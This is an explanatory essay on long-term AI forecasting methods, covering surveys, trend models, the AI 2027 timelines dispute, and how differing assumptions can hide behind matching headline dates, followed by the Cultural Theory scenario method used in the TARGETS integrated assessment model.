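# Scenario methods for long-term AI forecasting, and the assumptions behind forecasts that agree

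## Forecasts, scenarios and the steps from computing power to use

Long-term AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate when AI systems will reach given levels of ability, and how that will affect work, the economy and society. Forecasters most often ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and the choice of definition can move a forecast by decades.

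Most readers see these forecasts as a headline forecast, a single number or date such as a probability or a median year. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave one in October 2026 when he put AGI at 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026); in December 2025 he had said five to ten years. An interviewer can ask Hassabis for his reasons. An aggregate forecast combines many people's forecasts into one, for example by taking their median, and this discards the reasons those people had.

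### How surveys, platforms and trend models arrive at a date

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, explain how their answers became a date. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability: say, a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, which gives a probability $F_i(t)$ that person $i$ thinks the event will have happened by year $t$. They then averaged the curves:

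$$F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

The headline date is the year in which $F(t)$ reaches 0.5, which may not be a year that any respondent named. For "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, that year was 2047.

The forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. Half the respondents gave a year for each of three fixed probabilities, and their 50% date was 17 years away. The other half gave a probability for each of three fixed years, and their 50% date was 34 years away. The result also depends on how the answers are combined. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the question about all tasks with a sister question about all occupations, took the median instead of the mean, and got 2073 from the same data. He also recommends against reporting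 the median year alone, because the spread is so wide. A quarter of the experts gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. On the occupations question, the answers for 2080 and 2100 clustered near zero and near certainty, so few respondents gave answers close to the average.

The newest round, reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, moved the date for all tasks to 2042 and for all occupations to 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey samples from.

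Researchers can survey a standing panel frequently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey from April and May 2026 that used a demanding definition of AGI: a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. The 2050 figure is a conditional forecast because it assumes that the panel reaches agreement before 2100. Quoting it without that condition makes the experts sound more confident than they were. If we treat the panel's medians as one person's beliefs, the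 overall chance reaches 50% only where the conditional curve reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The conditional curve passes 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% between those years.

Forecasting platforms collect predictions continuously. On Metaculus, anyone can enter a prediction and revise it later, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy once the answer is known. On Manifold, people trade on outcomes as in a market. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the policy research organisation RAND, put the Metaculus community's median for AGI at about 2033 in early 2026, compared with about 2070 in 2020. They warn that a platform must replace "AGI" with something checkable to be able to settle its question, and that this is usually easier to achieve. That explains part of the gap between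 the platforms' forecasts and the surveys.

Trend models leave out the poll and extend a measured line. One popular line is the time horizon that the evaluation organisation METR measures: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. If the horizon is $H_0$ today, doubles every $d$ months and has to reach $H^*$, the wait is

$$d\cdot\log_2\!\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right)$$

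The 80%-success horizon from April 2026 is 1.5 hours. If automating a programmer's job requires a horizon of three working years, or about 6,000 hours, the horizon must double 12 times. At 5.5 months per doubling, it would reach that length in late 2031. If the job requires a horizon of only one working year and the doubling time is four months, the date is late 2029.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the same two changes between the end of 2025, when the group released its model, and April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses a more elaborate model that gives earlier dates than the bare formula. Kokotajlo's median for the "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid 2028. The term refers to the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.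 He shortened the doubling time because of new measurements, but lowered the requirement as a judgement, based on how impressive he found one new AI model.

Other models extrapolate different trends. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers graded AI output on thousands of text-based tasks. The success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds, success rates will reach 88–97% on most such tasks by 2030. Compute-based models compare the computing power available for training with an anchor such as the human brain. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of this type gave a median around 2050, and Sarma and colleagues cite reruns with newer trend data that give a date around 2030.

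All of these dates may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a small example of this underestimation, experts on the spring 2026 panel expected the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours, but METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed.

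### What a scenario is

A scenario is an internally consistent account of how the future could unfold, given without a claim that it will. A forecast gives a date or a probability, and events can eventually show it to be wrong. Readers can criticise a scenario long before then by asking whether the causes and events it describes fit together. People usually write several scenarios at once, because much of their value comes from the contrast between them. In practice, the distinction between scenarios and forecasts blurs. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, is a scenario that follows one path from the AI of its day to automated AI research, but many people will read it as a prediction because its title contains a year.

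The scenario method came out of Cold War planning. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, working for the US military at RAND, began describing possible futures in stories written as if by people living in them, which he called scenarios. He later applied the method to social forecasting and public policy at the Hudson Institute, which he founded in 1961. Meanwhile, in France, Gaston Berger was developing *la prospective*, which used pictures of a desirable future to guide public policy. Businesses took up scenarios in earnest through the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, where Pierre Wack started work on them in 1971. Two years later, the oil shock surprised companies that had based their plans on an "official future", typically a straight-line extension of past trends.

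By the turn of the century, the word "scenario" covered so many practices that van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues (2003), in *An updated scenario typology*, examined about 70 studies to sort them. Two of their distinctions are especially useful for AI. Exploratory scenarios, which they mostly call descriptive, describe what could happen, as Shell's global scenarios of 2001 did. Normative scenarios include a view of what is likely or desirable. Some of these work backwards from a chosen end. One European project, for example, set sustainable transport goals for 2020 and then looked for routes to them. Van Notten and colleagues concede that every scenario reflects its makers' values to some degree, so the two types differ in whether the makers state those values.

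They also distinguish qualitative scenarios, told as narratives, from quantitative ones, which usually come from a computer model. Narratives suit subjects that nobody can fully quantify, such as values and behaviour. Model builders have to state how much of one thing produces how much of another. Some projects use both. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, wrote storylines and then had modelling teams turn them into emissions figures.

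There are AI scenarios of each kind. *AI 2027* is exploratory and mainly narrative. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three quantitative exploratory scenarios. The research group Convergence Analysis discusses normative scenarios called "theories of victory", which are accounts of how humanity might avoid an AI catastrophe. Some scenario builders start from contrasting worldviews, while others start from a table of uncertain factors, called a morphological field, and systematically combine its entries.

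### Deep uncertainty

Scenarios are most useful under deep uncertainty, which means that people cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put into it. A car insurer does not know who will crash next year, but it has a long record of past crashes and an accepted way of counting them. AI forecasters have no such record for their largest questions. Good forecasting practice starts from a base rate, the frequency of an event among similar past cases. Convergence Analysis points out that there is no base rate for how often humanity has survived the arrival of transformative AI, because there are no past cases to count.

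Discussion has not closed the gap so far. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that rewarded superforecasters and subject experts for persuading each other, but after months of debate their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI had not converged. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

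Much of the disagreement concerns the use of AI to do AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, who agreed that AI systems could come to improve themselves recursively but disagreed about when. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that six years of progress could soon fit into two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. Estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, which suggests that some of the doubt about the speed-up was doubt that AI would reach that level of ability.

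Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Few people dispute this record, but there is disagreement about what follows from it.

### From chips to economic effect

Several steps separate a new chip from a change in national output, and any forecast of that change rests on assumptions about each step, stated or not. Chips and the electricity to run them supply compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Developers combine compute with data and algorithms to produce capability, meaning what a system can do. Demand is the extent to which people and firms want to use the system at its price. Deployment means putting capabilities that first existed in a laboratory into real products and work. The last step is the economic effect on output, wages and jobs.

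Later steps can also affect earlier ones. Revenue from deployed systems can pay for more chips, and AI that does AI research can raise capability before any customer sees it.

The later steps matter a great deal in the model of Korinek and colleagues, which estimates how different paths of AI capability would affect the United States economy up to 2030. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In their extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by that year, the economy grows 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

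Sarma and colleagues divide the same process into three stages. A capability exists once one system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Operational deployment comes when widely used products or workflows include the capability. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics at a significant scale. Compute comes before the first stage, and demand affects how long the second takes to arrive.

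Separating the stages resolves some well-known disagreements. AI researchers typically forecast when a capability will exist, while economists typically forecast the transformation. Sarma and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. They can both be right if society takes 15 years to get from the first stage to the third. That would be faster than electrification in American manufacturing, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after electricity was first used. AI may well spread faster, since software doesn't require rewiring a factory and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. But signing up is much easier than reorganising a firm, and those whom Sarma and colleagues call economic skeptics expect slow change even if highly capable systems arrive soon.

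The stages do not explain every gap between dates. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the date for automating all occupations is decades later than the date for automating all tasks. Both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", which conflicts with Sarma and colleagues' description of the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but suspect that the framing of the questions contributes to it.

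Disagreement is harder to notice when two people name the same date. Suppose one economist expects AGI in 2030 and a 15-year wait for large effects on jobs, while another expects AGI in 2042 and a three-year wait. Both expect those effects in 2045, so a survey asking for that date would record them as agreeing. Yet they would disagree about nearly everything a government might do in 2031. The thesis to test is that such cases are common, and that agreement on the last step, the economic effect, is therefore poor evidence of agreement on the earlier ones.

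The thesis would be false if nearly everyone held the same view of how capability turns into economic effect, because people who agreed on the effect would then have to agree on the capability as well. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found something like this in a survey of US adults and staff of the AI company Anthropic. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. Yet in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link between the two beliefs was very similar. This is only moderate evidence against the thesis, because two groups can share an average relation while individuals in each differ widely from it.

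## How different assumptions produce the same headline forecast

Many of the quantities people forecast about AI are products of other quantities, so forecasters can easily agree on the product while disagreeing about the factors. In an invented example, Ana and Ben both expect the amount of work that AI does to grow 1,000-fold by 2035. Ana expects most of this growth to come from better algorithms, which raise the output from each unit of compute, while Ben expects most of it to come from more chips. Both expect the energy needed for a unit of compute to fall 5-fold.

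| Growth by 2035 | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| Output per unit of compute | 100-fold | 10-fold |
| AI work done | 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Electricity use | 2-fold | 20-fold |

Someone planning power stations would learn almost nothing from the number on which Ana and Ben agree.

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which makes the general reason easier to see. Let $a$ be the base-10 logarithm of growth in compute and $b$ the logarithm of growth in output per unit. Ana holds $a=1$ and $b=2$, Ben holds $a=2$ and $b=1$, and for both of them $a+b=3$. In any group of forecasters,

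$$\mathrm{Var}(a+b)=\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(b)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

The variance measures how much the group's beliefs differ. The covariance is negative when people who expect more than average on one part tend to expect less than average on the other. For Ana and Ben, each variance is 0.25 and the covariance is −0.25, so the total's variance is 0.25 + 0.25 + 2(−0.25) = 0. The logarithm of electricity use is $a$ minus a constant that both accept, so it has the same variance as $a$, 0.25.

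The covariance might be negative for ordinary reasons. Someone who expects chips to run short may also expect developers to work harder on efficiency. A forecaster may also start from a date that sounds reasonable, perhaps one already in print, and adjust the inputs until they produce it. But the covariance can just as well be positive. A person who is optimistic about AI will tend to give high numbers for both parts, and then forecasts of the total differ more than forecasts of either part. To find out which it is, researchers would have to ask the same people for the parts as well as the total and split up the variance of their answers.

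Probabilities can hide disagreement in the same way. Suppose Ana and Ben both give a 40% chance that AI will do most office work by 2035, and that they have both thought about whether compute will keep growing at its recent pace until 2030. Ben thinks this is as likely as not. He gives AI a 60% chance if the growth continues and 20% if it stops:

$$0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.2=0.40$$

Ana gives continued growth only a 20% chance. She would be at 80% if it happened, but she is still at 30% if it doesn't, because she trusts the algorithms:

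$$0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.3=0.40$$

Whether compute keeps growing is a crux for both Ben and Ana, meaning a question whose answer would change their view of the main question. If the growth continues, Ben moves to 60% and Ana to 80%. If it stops, Ben drops to 20% and Ana to 30%. Their forecasts match now but will differ once they learn whether the growth continued.

### What a median or an average discards

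An organiser who collects only the totals will report 1,000-fold growth and a 40% chance, with no sign of disagreement. Asking for the component forecasts too helps only if the organiser keeps each person's answers together. The plain average of Ana's and Ben's forecasts is 55-fold for both compute and output per unit. Multiplying those averages gives 3,025-fold growth in AI work, about three times what either of them expects. Averaging the logarithms instead gives about 32-fold for each component and a product of 1,000-fold, but it implies that electricity use will grow about 6-fold, which neither of them believes.

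Averaging whole probability distributions, as AI Impacts does with its survey answers, preserves the spread of possible dates, which a median year omits. But the average doesn't show who believed what. If everyone on one panel gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, while half the members of another say 90% and half say 10%, the averaged curves for both panels pass through 50% in 2040. Members of the first panel would probably all be interested in the same new evidence, while members of the second have a disagreement to resolve.

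An average is also hard to update. If compute stops growing, the average of Ana's and Ben's forecasts falls from 40% to 25%, but nobody could calculate the new average without knowing their conditional forecasts.

### When forecasters reject the model

People can also supply a model's inputs and then reject its output. The Forecasting Research Institute recorded a case of this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose participants still disagreed about extinction after months of debate. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast, among other things, how much the largest AI training run would cost and how quickly algorithms would improve. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with the institute in 2023, uses those forecasts as inputs to a model of when transformative AI will arrive.

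The model was the Direct Approach, which the research group Epoch released in May 2023. It starts from scaling laws, the measured relation between the compute used to train an AI system and the system's performance. It extrapolates these laws to estimate how much compute transformative AI would need. It then projects how much compute developers will be able to afford each year and how much more they will get from it as algorithms improve. The forecast date is when this supply meets the requirement.

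Epoch's default inputs, which continue past trends, gave a median of 2036. Epoch's range for yearly growth in spending was 34% to 91%, while the tournament's superforecasters expected 6% to 11% and its experts 6% to 20%, according to Hadshar. The superforecasters also expected slower algorithmic progress than the bottom of Epoch's range. These differences all pushed the forecast later instead of canceling out, so the median moved to 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs and 2052 with the experts'.

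Even so, the model's output was far above the forecasters' direct answers in the institute's survey at the end of the tournament.

| Chance by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI, from the model with their inputs | 53% | 65% |
| Transformative AI, asked directly | 3.75% | 16% |
| AGI, asked directly | 13% | 25% |

The figures 35% and 46% are sometimes quoted as the model's outputs, but they come from one line in the post's caveats and contradict its tables. The 35% also appears in a companion analysis, where Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, and it probably came from there.

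The forecasters' probabilities give a sense of how firmly they rejected the Direct Approach. Suppose a superforecaster accepts that transformative AI has a 53% chance if the model is right, and gives the model a weight $w$. Their overall probability must be at least $0.53w$. The superforecasters' stated figure was 3.75%, so $w$ can be no more than about 7%. For the experts, the limit is about 25%.

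Part of the gap comes from the last step, from capability to economic effect. The survey defined transformative AI by its economic effect, a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. It defined AGI mainly as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, and superforecasters thought this more than three times as likely as that growth. If the Direct Approach forecasts capability, AGI is the fairer comparison. The gap is then 40 percentage points for both groups, which is still very large.

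It's less clear what the forecasters were rejecting. Nobody in the tournament forecast the compute requirement, so Hadshar kept Epoch's estimate of it. One forecaster may reject the model's structure because they think no amount of scaling would produce transformative AI, while another may accept the structure but think the requirement is a million times higher. Both would give a low probability for 2070, and readers can't tell from the published numbers which view a forecaster held. Hadshar judges from the forecasters' comments that they would probably not have accepted the model's assumptions or its remaining inputs.

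The inputs that the tournament did supply were also an inexact match. Its question about algorithms was about image-classification efficiency on one benchmark, while the model's input covers language as well as vision. Hadshar inferred yearly growth in spending from forecasts for 2024 and 2050, and only 14 to 19 experts answered the relevant questions. Better-matched inputs could change the 53% considerably, but only a very large change would close the gap. Cotra's model, which sets the requirement differently, gave 35% from the superforecasters' inputs, still nine times their stated figure.

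The forecasters may still have been wrong to reject the models, since their forecasts of near-term progress were too low. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run in 2024 was $35 million, although GPT-4 had probably cost about $50 million to train before the tournament closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI actually made on four benchmarks, while specialists gave 24.6%.

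### When the shape of a curve sets the date

The tournament's forecasters had not built the models they disagreed with. People who build their own can have a different problem, in which one choice about the shape of a curve largely determines the forecast and the inputs readers would expect to matter have little effect. A 2025 dispute over the timelines model behind *AI 2027* is a good example.

The AI Futures Project published the model in April 2025, together with the scenario. It forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extended METR's time horizon at 80% success, starting from 15 minutes. The forecasters gave a weight of 40–45% to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the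 first doubling takes $T_0$ months and each later one takes $r$ times as long as the last, then $n$ doublings take

$$T_0\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

If the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months ($T_0=4.5$) and each later doubling takes 90% as long as the one before ($r=0.9$), any number of doublings takes less than 4.5/0.1 = 45 months in total. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years.

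titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), pointed out what follows from this. The writer, a computational physicist who publishes under that name, observed that one could start from a horizon of a nanosecond, require a horizon of a trillion years, and still get a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

The model's two main forecasters disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. One said 1.5 months and the other said 10 years. On an ordinary exponential curve with a 4.5-month doubling time, the shorter requirement takes about 45 months to reach and the longer one about 73. On the superexponential curve, which starts with the same doubling time but shortens each doubling by 10%, they take about 29 and 37 months. The gap shrinks from about 28 months to eight, so the forecasters seem to agree. Changing the 10% shortening to 8% has a larger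 effect, since it delays the point at which the horizon becomes infinite from 45 months to 56. Yet the original simulations kept this parameter fixed while varying many others.

The model was less rigid than this curve because it also gave weight to slower ones. When a reader on Reddit changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median moved to 2035. But the most likely date was still mid-2026, which is absurd when the starting system can barely do anything.

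titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 measurements. The fits were almost equally good, so the past data could not settle which curve was right. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) accepted some of the criticisms but rejected the conclusion that the model was bad. The group had paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. Fixing everything they raised, along with a few smaller problems, moved one forecaster's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

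The group agreed that the date of infinity depends only on the current doubling time and the rate at which doublings get shorter. But it argued that the nanosecond example shouldn't assume far weaker AI today while keeping the current doubling time the same. How hard the next doubling is should depend on how capable AI already is, so if AI were far weaker, the current doubling time should also be longer. That would shift the whole curve later.

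This is a fair answer to the nanosecond example. The remaining disagreement is about whether there is reason to expect a superexponential curve. The group's main argument starts from the fact that METR measures a task by how long it takes a human. By that measure, an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so if developers can build one with a finite amount of compute, the curve must bend upwards somewhere. titotal doubted that infinite horizons make sense. He also doubted that long tasks get easier for AI, since there is much less training material for year-long projects than for short ones.

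The group's argument gives a good reason to expect a bend eventually, but the forecast date depends on when the bend starts and how sharp it is. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, wrote that he intuitively expected the substantial bend at tasks that take weeks to months, so he thought the formula was too aggressive at short horizons. He kept it because he had found nothing better that was as simple.

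By then the group was about to replace the model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031 when Lifland's parameters were all at their medians. The group broke the five years down by cause:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI that helps with AI research | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
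| Compute for experiments added as a limit on research | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the five-year delay came from measured progress being slower than the old parameters had predicted. Most of the rest came from changes in how the group modelled AI research. For example, the old model included an unnoticed assumption that improvements to AI software do not get harder to find. A reader who saw only the headline might well have concluded that AI progress had stalled.

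The new model also shows how different assumptions can produce nearly the same date. With Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters, it puts the automated coder in 2029 if time horizons grow superexponentially and in 2034 if they grow exponentially. But the exponential date moves to 2030 if horizons double about every four months, as they have in recent data. The 2029 and 2030 forecasts still differ about later years, because horizons soon reach infinity on the superexponential curve but keep doubling every four months on the exponential one.

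Kokotajlo's forecast had moved earlier again by the first update of 2026. In another update that year, the AI Futures Project moved its headline dates only slightly earlier, although it reported noticeable improvements to both the modelling and the evidence behind them.

### When wording creates the disagreement

The opposite mistake is to see disagreement between forecasts that differ mostly because they answer different questions. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, while the date for "full automation of labour", a related question about occupations, was 2116. Both dates come from one survey of one profession, but someone who saw them in separate articles could easily think they came from opposing camps.

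The 69-year gap is also hard to defend as a forecast. Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for automating every occupation should be no later than the date for automating every task, at least if respondents followed the instruction to ignore adoption.

These figures are now out of date, but the gap remains. The changes that Sarma and colleagues report between rounds imply dates of 2060 and 2164 in the 2022 survey, a gap of 104 years. Both forecasts have moved earlier with each round, and in the newest round the gap was 56 years. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing alone shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the date for high-level machine intelligence moved between 2022 and 2023 (13 years).

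The XPT has an even clearer example, because the event was the same in both questions. Hadshar reports that in the survey at the end of the tournament, experts gave a 16% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, in a question that labeled this "transformative AI". They gave 10% in another question without the label and with a deadline of 2100, even though an event can't be less likely to happen by a later date. During the tournament itself, the experts who later completed the survey had given the 2100 version 16.9%.

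## Building scenarios from contrasting worldviews

Ana's and Ben's forecasts matched because their different beliefs about chips and algorithms multiplied to the same result. A scenario builder can start from the beliefs instead, run a model separately for each coherent set, and see how far the results differ. Marjolein van Asselt and Jan Rotmans developed a method for this in the 1990s at RIVM, the Dutch National Institute of Public Health and the Environment. They applied it to population, climate and other global problems, but it would work just as well for rival worldviews about AI.

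RIVM's own reports show why such a method was useful. *Uncertainty & RIVM's Environmental Outlooks* (van Asselt, Langendonck et al., 2001) explains that the institute took its economic scenarios from CPB, the Dutch government's economic forecasting bureau. CPB assumed that strong growth in the Netherlands would coincide with strong growth abroad, which would give people less reason to migrate. Its scenarios therefore paired high economic growth with low population growth, or the reverse. Because of this assumption, no scenario combined high economic and population growth with slow technical progress, a future that would have been hard on the environment.

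The method makes such beliefs explicit and varies them together. It has five steps:

1. List the uncertainties in a model and pick those that are both large and important to the decision.
2. Describe a few perspectives. Each combines a worldview (beliefs about how the world works) with a management style (how someone with those beliefs would try to steer it).
3. Translate each perspective into a model route, which is one path through the model with the equations and parameter values that the perspective would choose.
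4. Run every worldview with every management style.
5. Compare the outcomes, looking for policies that do acceptably under all the worldviews and for policies that depend on one of them being right.

The first step needs judgement, even with a checklist. *Uncertainty in integrated assessment modelling* (Rotmans and van Asselt, 2001) recommends perspectives mainly for uncertainties that statistics handle badly, such as conflicting evidence and differences in values. A probability distribution may be enough where good measurements exist.

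### Hierarchists, egalitarians and individualists

The perspectives could come from competing hypotheses, schools of thought within a science, or interviews. Van Asselt and Rotmans took theirs from Cultural Theory, an anthropological theory that Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky brought into the study of risk in 1982. It sorts people along two dimensions, "grid" and "group". *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature* defines grid as how much regulation of individual behaviour a person favours, and group as how far they prefer collective to individual life. Hierarchists are high on both and individualists are low on both. Egalitarians are high on group and low on grid, while fatalists are high on grid and low on group.

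The first five rows below come from *Uncertainty in perspective* (van Asselt and Rotmans, 1996). The last two give policies that the team later assigned to each perspective in a global model.

| | Hierarchist | Egalitarian | Individualist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | Tolerant within limits | Fragile | Robust |
| People | Sinful | Good and malleable | Self-seeking |
| Risk | Accepts it | Avoids it | Seeks it |
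| Main value | Stability | Equity | Growth |
| Management style | Control | Prevention | Adaptation |
| Energy policy | No carbon tax, moderate research programmes | Carbon tax nearing $500 per tonne of carbon in 2020, research on renewables | No carbon tax |
| Land policy | Planned farming and reforestation | Ecological farming without fertilisers | Intensive farming, including genetic engineering |

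Each column is meant to be internally consistent. Someone who thinks nature is fragile has a reason to prevent damage before it happens, while someone who thinks nature is robust can wait and adapt. The table omits fatalists, who doubt that anyone can steer events and so have no management style to test.

These types are caricatures. Rotmans and van Asselt concede that the scheme is rigid and cannot cover the full variety of perspectives, but say they found no better typology. The types also vary somewhat between versions. The hierarchist accepts risk in the 1996 version but is averse to it in the 2001 report, which renames this type the "controllist".

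Surveys raise a more serious doubt. The psychologist Karl Dake devised questionnaires that score people on hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism, and researchers have compared these scores with how dangerous people think various hazards are. *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 1998) reports that the scores explained only about 5% of the variance in perceived risk in later, mainly European, studies. Correcting for the unreliability of the questionnaires raises this to 7%. Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris surveyed a representative sample of 1,022 people in France about 20 risks and found that the scores explained at most 6% of the variance. If the scores explain 5%, knowing them reduces the typical error in predicting a person's answer by only about 2.5%, because $\sqrt{1-0.05}\approx0.975$.

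Sjöberg also gave the original American questionnaire and a list of 36 social concerns to 141 members of a church organisation in California. Hierarchy and individualism scores were related to the concerns in almost the same way (the two patterns had a correlation of 0.96). A scale of liberal and conservative policy preferences produced nearly the same pattern with the sign reversed. In this small and unusual sample, the three perspectives looked a lot like the two sides of American politics.

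Defenders of the theory answer that other predictors of risk perception do worse. *Public perceptions of climate tipping points*, which uses a later version of Cultural Theory, cites evidence that worldviews explain perceptions of risk better than education, income, personality or political ideology. This comparison gives the theory little support, since Brenot and colleagues found that gender, class and education were also weak predictors, and Sjöberg's result makes it doubtful that worldview and ideology are separate. Johnson, Swedlow and Mayorga (2020), in *Cultural theory and cultural cognition theory survey measures*, tested newer questionnaires and still found only modest predictive power, though somewhat more among people who knew more about politics.

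Another defence of cultural theory is that the surveys test the wrong thing. Johnson and Swedlow (2021), in *Cultural Theory's Contributions to Risk Analysis*, present it as a theory about institutions, in which patterns of social relations produce the biases. If so, a questionnaire that treats people as isolated individuals could miss much of the effect. This defence may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test.

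Scenario builders need less from Cultural Theory than psychologists do. They use its types to vary a model's assumptions widely, which can work even if no real person is a pure hierarchist. But the surveys weaken the method's main attraction, which is that it keeps linked beliefs together. If a person's worldview predicts so little about how they see particular risks, the links in a model route must come largely from whoever built it.

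### Nine futures from one model

The team tested the method mainly with TARGETS, the Tool to Assess Regional and Global Environmental and health Targets for Sustainability. TARGETS is an integrated assessment model, meaning it joins simplified models of different subjects: population and health, energy, climate, water, and land and food. The team built three worldviews and three management styles into it, making nine combinations.

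| Management style | Hierarchist world | Egalitarian world | Individualist world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist | Utopia | Dystopia | Dystopia |
| Egalitarian | Dystopia | Utopia | Dystopia |
| Individualist | Dystopia | Dystopia | Utopia |

*Uncertainties in perspective*, a chapter of Rotmans and de Vries's book on TARGETS (1997), calls a run a utopia when the management style matches the worldview, so that the planners are right about how the world works. The other six runs are dystopias, in which the planners are wrong. For example, an individualist policy in an egalitarian world imposes no carbon tax even though the climate reacts strongly to carbon dioxide.

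The first trial, reported in RIVM's *Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Modelling. A Cultural Perspective Based Approach* (1995), covered only the fertility and climate parts of TARGETS. The team ran the fertility routes and could explain differences between population projections by the beliefs behind them, whereas earlier techniques would have given a minimum, a maximum and a best guess. Because building the model took longer than planned, the climate routes were only described in words, and were quantified later in the 1997 book.

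The word "utopia" is misleading here, because it means only that the planners understood their world. In the egalitarian utopia, the world warms by about 3.5 °C by the end of the 21st century, even though the concentration of carbon dioxide stays relatively low. In the individualist utopia, the concentration rises to about twice its level at the time, but warming is only about 1 °C.

The explanation is feedbacks, the processes by which warming causes changes that strengthen or weaken it. They strongly amplify warming on the egalitarian route and strongly dampen it on the individualist route. Warming depends roughly on how many times the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles. On the individualist route, one doubling produces about 1 °C of warming, while on the egalitarian route less than one doubling produces 3.5 °C. If we ignore other influences on temperature, a doubling therefore has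 more than 3.5 times as large an effect on the egalitarian route.

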